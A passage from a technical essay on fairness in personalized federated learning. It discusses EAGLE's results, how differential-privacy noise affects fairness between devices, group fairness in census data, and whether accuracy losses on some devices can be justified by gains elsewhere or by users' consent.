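| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7% |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3% |
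| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8% |

At λ = 3 the gaps are almost equal, but they are all positive, so every device would have done better training alone. At λ = 0.3 the worst-off device does slightly better than with federated averaging, but the gaps are no more equal than before. The method was meant to deliver both equality and a good result for the worst-off device, but neither setting delivered both.

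In a test with ten devices and very uneven handwriting data, λ = 1 worked better. It reduced the variance of the gaps from 0.033 to 0.020, and accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 68.7%. The worst-off device's gap also fell, from 0.106 to 0.073, though it varied by more than 0.1 between runs. A positive gap means the device was still better off alone.

EAGLE requires a good estimate of what each device could achieve alone, and every device must be available throughout training. Hospitals might meet both requirements, but phones could not. EAGLE also produces one shared model. A personalized version would give each device its own parameters to adjust, so it could aim for equal gains without lowering one device's accuracy to help another.

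### Privacy noise

Privacy protection can also make devices less equal. Under differential privacy, each device adds random noise to the update it uploads, which limits what anyone can learn about a single training example from the update. The noise carries over into the shared model and into personalized models that stay close to it.

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, analysed how the noise added for privacy affects fairness in a version of Ditto. For a linear model, they proved that more noise increases the variance of losses across devices. They also proved that as the noise grows, a weaker pull toward the shared model gives the most equal losses. Devices should therefore rely more on their own data when privacy makes the shared model less reliable.

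The experiments used 20 devices and a scale on which 0 means a local-only model and 2 means the shared model. The best settings were 0.01 with little noise and 0.005 with more noise, both very close to training alone. That is reasonable for devices with plenty of data. A phone with 20 messages needs the shared model much more, so it would either take on the shared model's noise or overfit to its own messages. The analysis doesn't cover this problem because it assumes that all devices have equal amounts of data.

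The evidence on real networks also has limits. Zhao and colleagues measure fairness on training losses, which can look equal even when some devices have overfitted. They report that their method's accuracy advantage over its rivals is at least 9.66% in their abstract but 48.16% in their conclusion, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Noise can also reduce the number of devices counted as hurt. It makes the shared model less accurate, so fewer personalized models may perform worse than the shared one. A federation could therefore degrade its shared model and, as a result, meet the standard that no device loses.

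### Differences between groups of people

All four standards compare devices. Group fairness compares people of different races, sexes or ages, and a federation can do well on one while doing badly on the other. One common measure, statistical parity, is the difference between two groups in how often a model gives the favourable answer:

| P(yes | group a) − P(yes | group b) |

Another measure, equality of opportunity, makes the same comparison only among people for whom "yes" is the right answer.

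In *Enhancing Group Fairness in Federated Learning Through Personalization*, Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) measured such gaps in US census data, treating each state as one device. The task was to predict whether a person had a job. They rescaled six states' data to make the states less alike.

Every personalization method tested had higher accuracy than federated averaging and a smaller gap between men and women. The two groups were similar in size and employment rate, so changes that improved accuracy tended to help both. The gap between white and non-white people was slightly larger than under federated averaging for methods that grouped similar states or limited how far each state's updates could move. Most states had few examples of employed non-white people, and learning from other states helped to make up for that. Fine-tuning made this gap smaller than federated averaging did,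 perhaps because it starts from a model trained on everyone's data.

These gaps are averages over the states, so the gap could have grown in some states without the averages showing it. They also don't apply to a phone with one owner, because it doesn't have two groups to compare. For phones, the corresponding measure is the share of each group's devices that personalization hurts. Suppose personalization hurts 50 of 1,000 phones, and 100 of the owners speak a minority dialect. If 20 of the hurt phones belong to those speakers, their loss rate is 20%, compared with 3.3% for everyone else. The overall rate of 5% doesn't show this difference.

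No study seems to report such a breakdown for devices that lost accuracy compared with the shared model. The evidence is indirect. Most losses were on devices with few examples, and the phones on which Google's shared model had performed poorly gained more than the others. This suggests that users who lose accuracy are often people who type little and whose writing is similar to everyone else's, rather than members of a group for which the shared model performs poorly.

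That is a guess about phones in general, and it could be wrong for a particular group. People who type little may be older on average, or have cheaper phones that store less text. Motley's TED transcripts would allow a first check, because the 40% loss rate combines English and Spanish devices, which could be counted separately. In a real federation, the server could collect a separate histogram of accuracy changes for each language setting.

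### Does one device's gain have to cost another?

A shared model does set devices against each other, because any change to its parameters reaches all of them. Personalization seems different. One could argue that it involves no trade-off between devices at all, from three premises:

1. Personalized models are separate, so when one phone adjusts its copy, the predictions on other phones stay the same.
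2. The shared model remains available to every device.
3. Each device can use whichever of the two models is better for it.

If all three hold, device i gets an accuracy of max(Gᵢ, Pᵢ), the better of its shared and personalized results. No device does worse than it would with the shared model, and none gives up a gain from personalization. In outcome A of the earlier three-device example, device 3 would return to the shared model, and the mean would rise from 77.3% to 77.7%. In the keyboard example, letting each phone keep the shared value if its owner is close enough to the average would lower the average error from 0.50 to 0.43, with no phone hurt in expectation.

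The first premise is true of plain fine-tuning and Ditto, but not of methods that train shared and personal parts together, such as pFedMe and the joint versions of partial personalization. In those methods, a device's personal layers affect the update it sends, and therefore the shared layers that every device receives.

The alternative is to finish the shared model first and then train only the personal part. In experiments by Pillutla and colleagues, this lowered average accuracy with personal adapters by 0.1 pp on Stack Overflow, 0.5 pp on handwritten characters and 2.6 pp on landmark photos. With a personal input layer on Stack Overflow, it raised accuracy by 0.5 pp. Keeping devices separate therefore reduces average accuracy on some tasks, though often only slightly.

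The second premise can also hold under joint training, because the server still has the shared model from before that training began. A device would have to store that model as well as the new one, which defeats part of the purpose of personalizing only a few parameters. Designing the shared model mainly as a starting point for personalization can also make it a better or worse fallback. The Reddit experiment included two shared models whose second half of training used loss functions meant for personalization. With one, the number of devices that did worse than their local-only models fell from 53 to 27, and with the other it rose to 108.

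The third premise is the weakest, because acceptance tests often pick the wrong model. These errors create a trade-off between average accuracy and the number of devices hurt. The trade-off arises because we don't know which model is better for each device, not because one device's gain requires another's loss. More test data would therefore reduce both the losses and the missed gains.

If the server picks one learning rate and one penalty for all devices, a setting that suits most of them can harm a minority. Li and colleagues let each device choose its own penalty from three values, but used a fixed value for devices with fewer than four validation examples. Even with five or ten examples, though, the choice depends mostly on luck.

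In practice, the trade-off therefore comes from limited data and from someone making decisions for many devices at once, not from having a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among them. Anyone who thinks devices should be equally accurate also faces a conflict that no amount of data would remove. When device 3 goes back to the shared model in the example above, the spread rises from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Preventing that increase would mean leaving device 3 with a worse model, which would benefit nobody.

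### Small losses for some and large gains for many

Even if nobody's loss pays for another's gain, the federation still has to decide whether to offer personalization to devices that might lose. Adding up gains and losses favours it strongly in the keyboard example. Among phones with 20 messages, 44% lose 0.17 on average and 56% gain 1.02. The losses would have to count almost eight times as much as the gains before personalization did more harm than good:

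(0.56 × 1.02) / (0.44 × 0.17) ≈ 7.7

It may be fairer to judge the move by what each owner could expect beforehand. Given the messages on any one of these phones, moving halfway has a lower expected error than staying with the shared value. If a phone's messages average one word above the shared value, the expected squared error is 0.50 after moving and 0.75 without. Some phones will still end up worse off, but their owners would find it hard to complain that the federation had sacrificed them for the others, because moving lowered the expected error for each phone.

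This defence fails when the losses are predictable. Moving halfway can be expected to hurt phones with only five messages, and the federation could exempt them with a simple threshold on message count. Gains on other phones don't justify omitting the threshold, because those phones would keep their gains with it in place.

Whether to require that no device ends up worse off also depends on the stakes. If next-word suggestions are right 16% of the time instead of 18%, the phone's owner has to type a few more letters. If a hospital's model misses more tumours than the shared model did, the harm falls on patients, who chose neither model. The requirement is too strict for a keyboard, where enforcing it would deny many people a better model to spare others a trivial loss, but it is much more reasonable for a medical model. Hospitals also tend to have more test data than phones, so they can come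 closer to meeting it, though they may still have few cases of rare diseases.

Small, unpredictable losses are easier to justify when device owners consent to them. Someone who turns on personalization knowing that it usually helps but sometimes makes suggestions worse has accepted that risk. This argument holds only if the notice discloses the risk. Gboard's setting is called "Personalize for you", which suggests an improvement for every owner.

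Being able to switch the feature off protects owners less than it seems, because they would struggle to notice that their suggestions had become less accurate. To detect a fall in accuracy from 18% to 16% with reasonable confidence, an owner would have to count correct suggestions over about 2,800 words before the change and another 2,800 after it. A phone that ran both models in the background could show the owner the result and its uncertainty, or switch back automatically.

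Consent is a much weaker justification for losses that the provider could predict and easily prevent. The owner of a phone with five stored messages has no way of knowing that this is too few, but the provider does. When a hospital agrees to personalize a model, its patients have not consented, so the hospital still has to check that the new model is at least as good for them as the old one.
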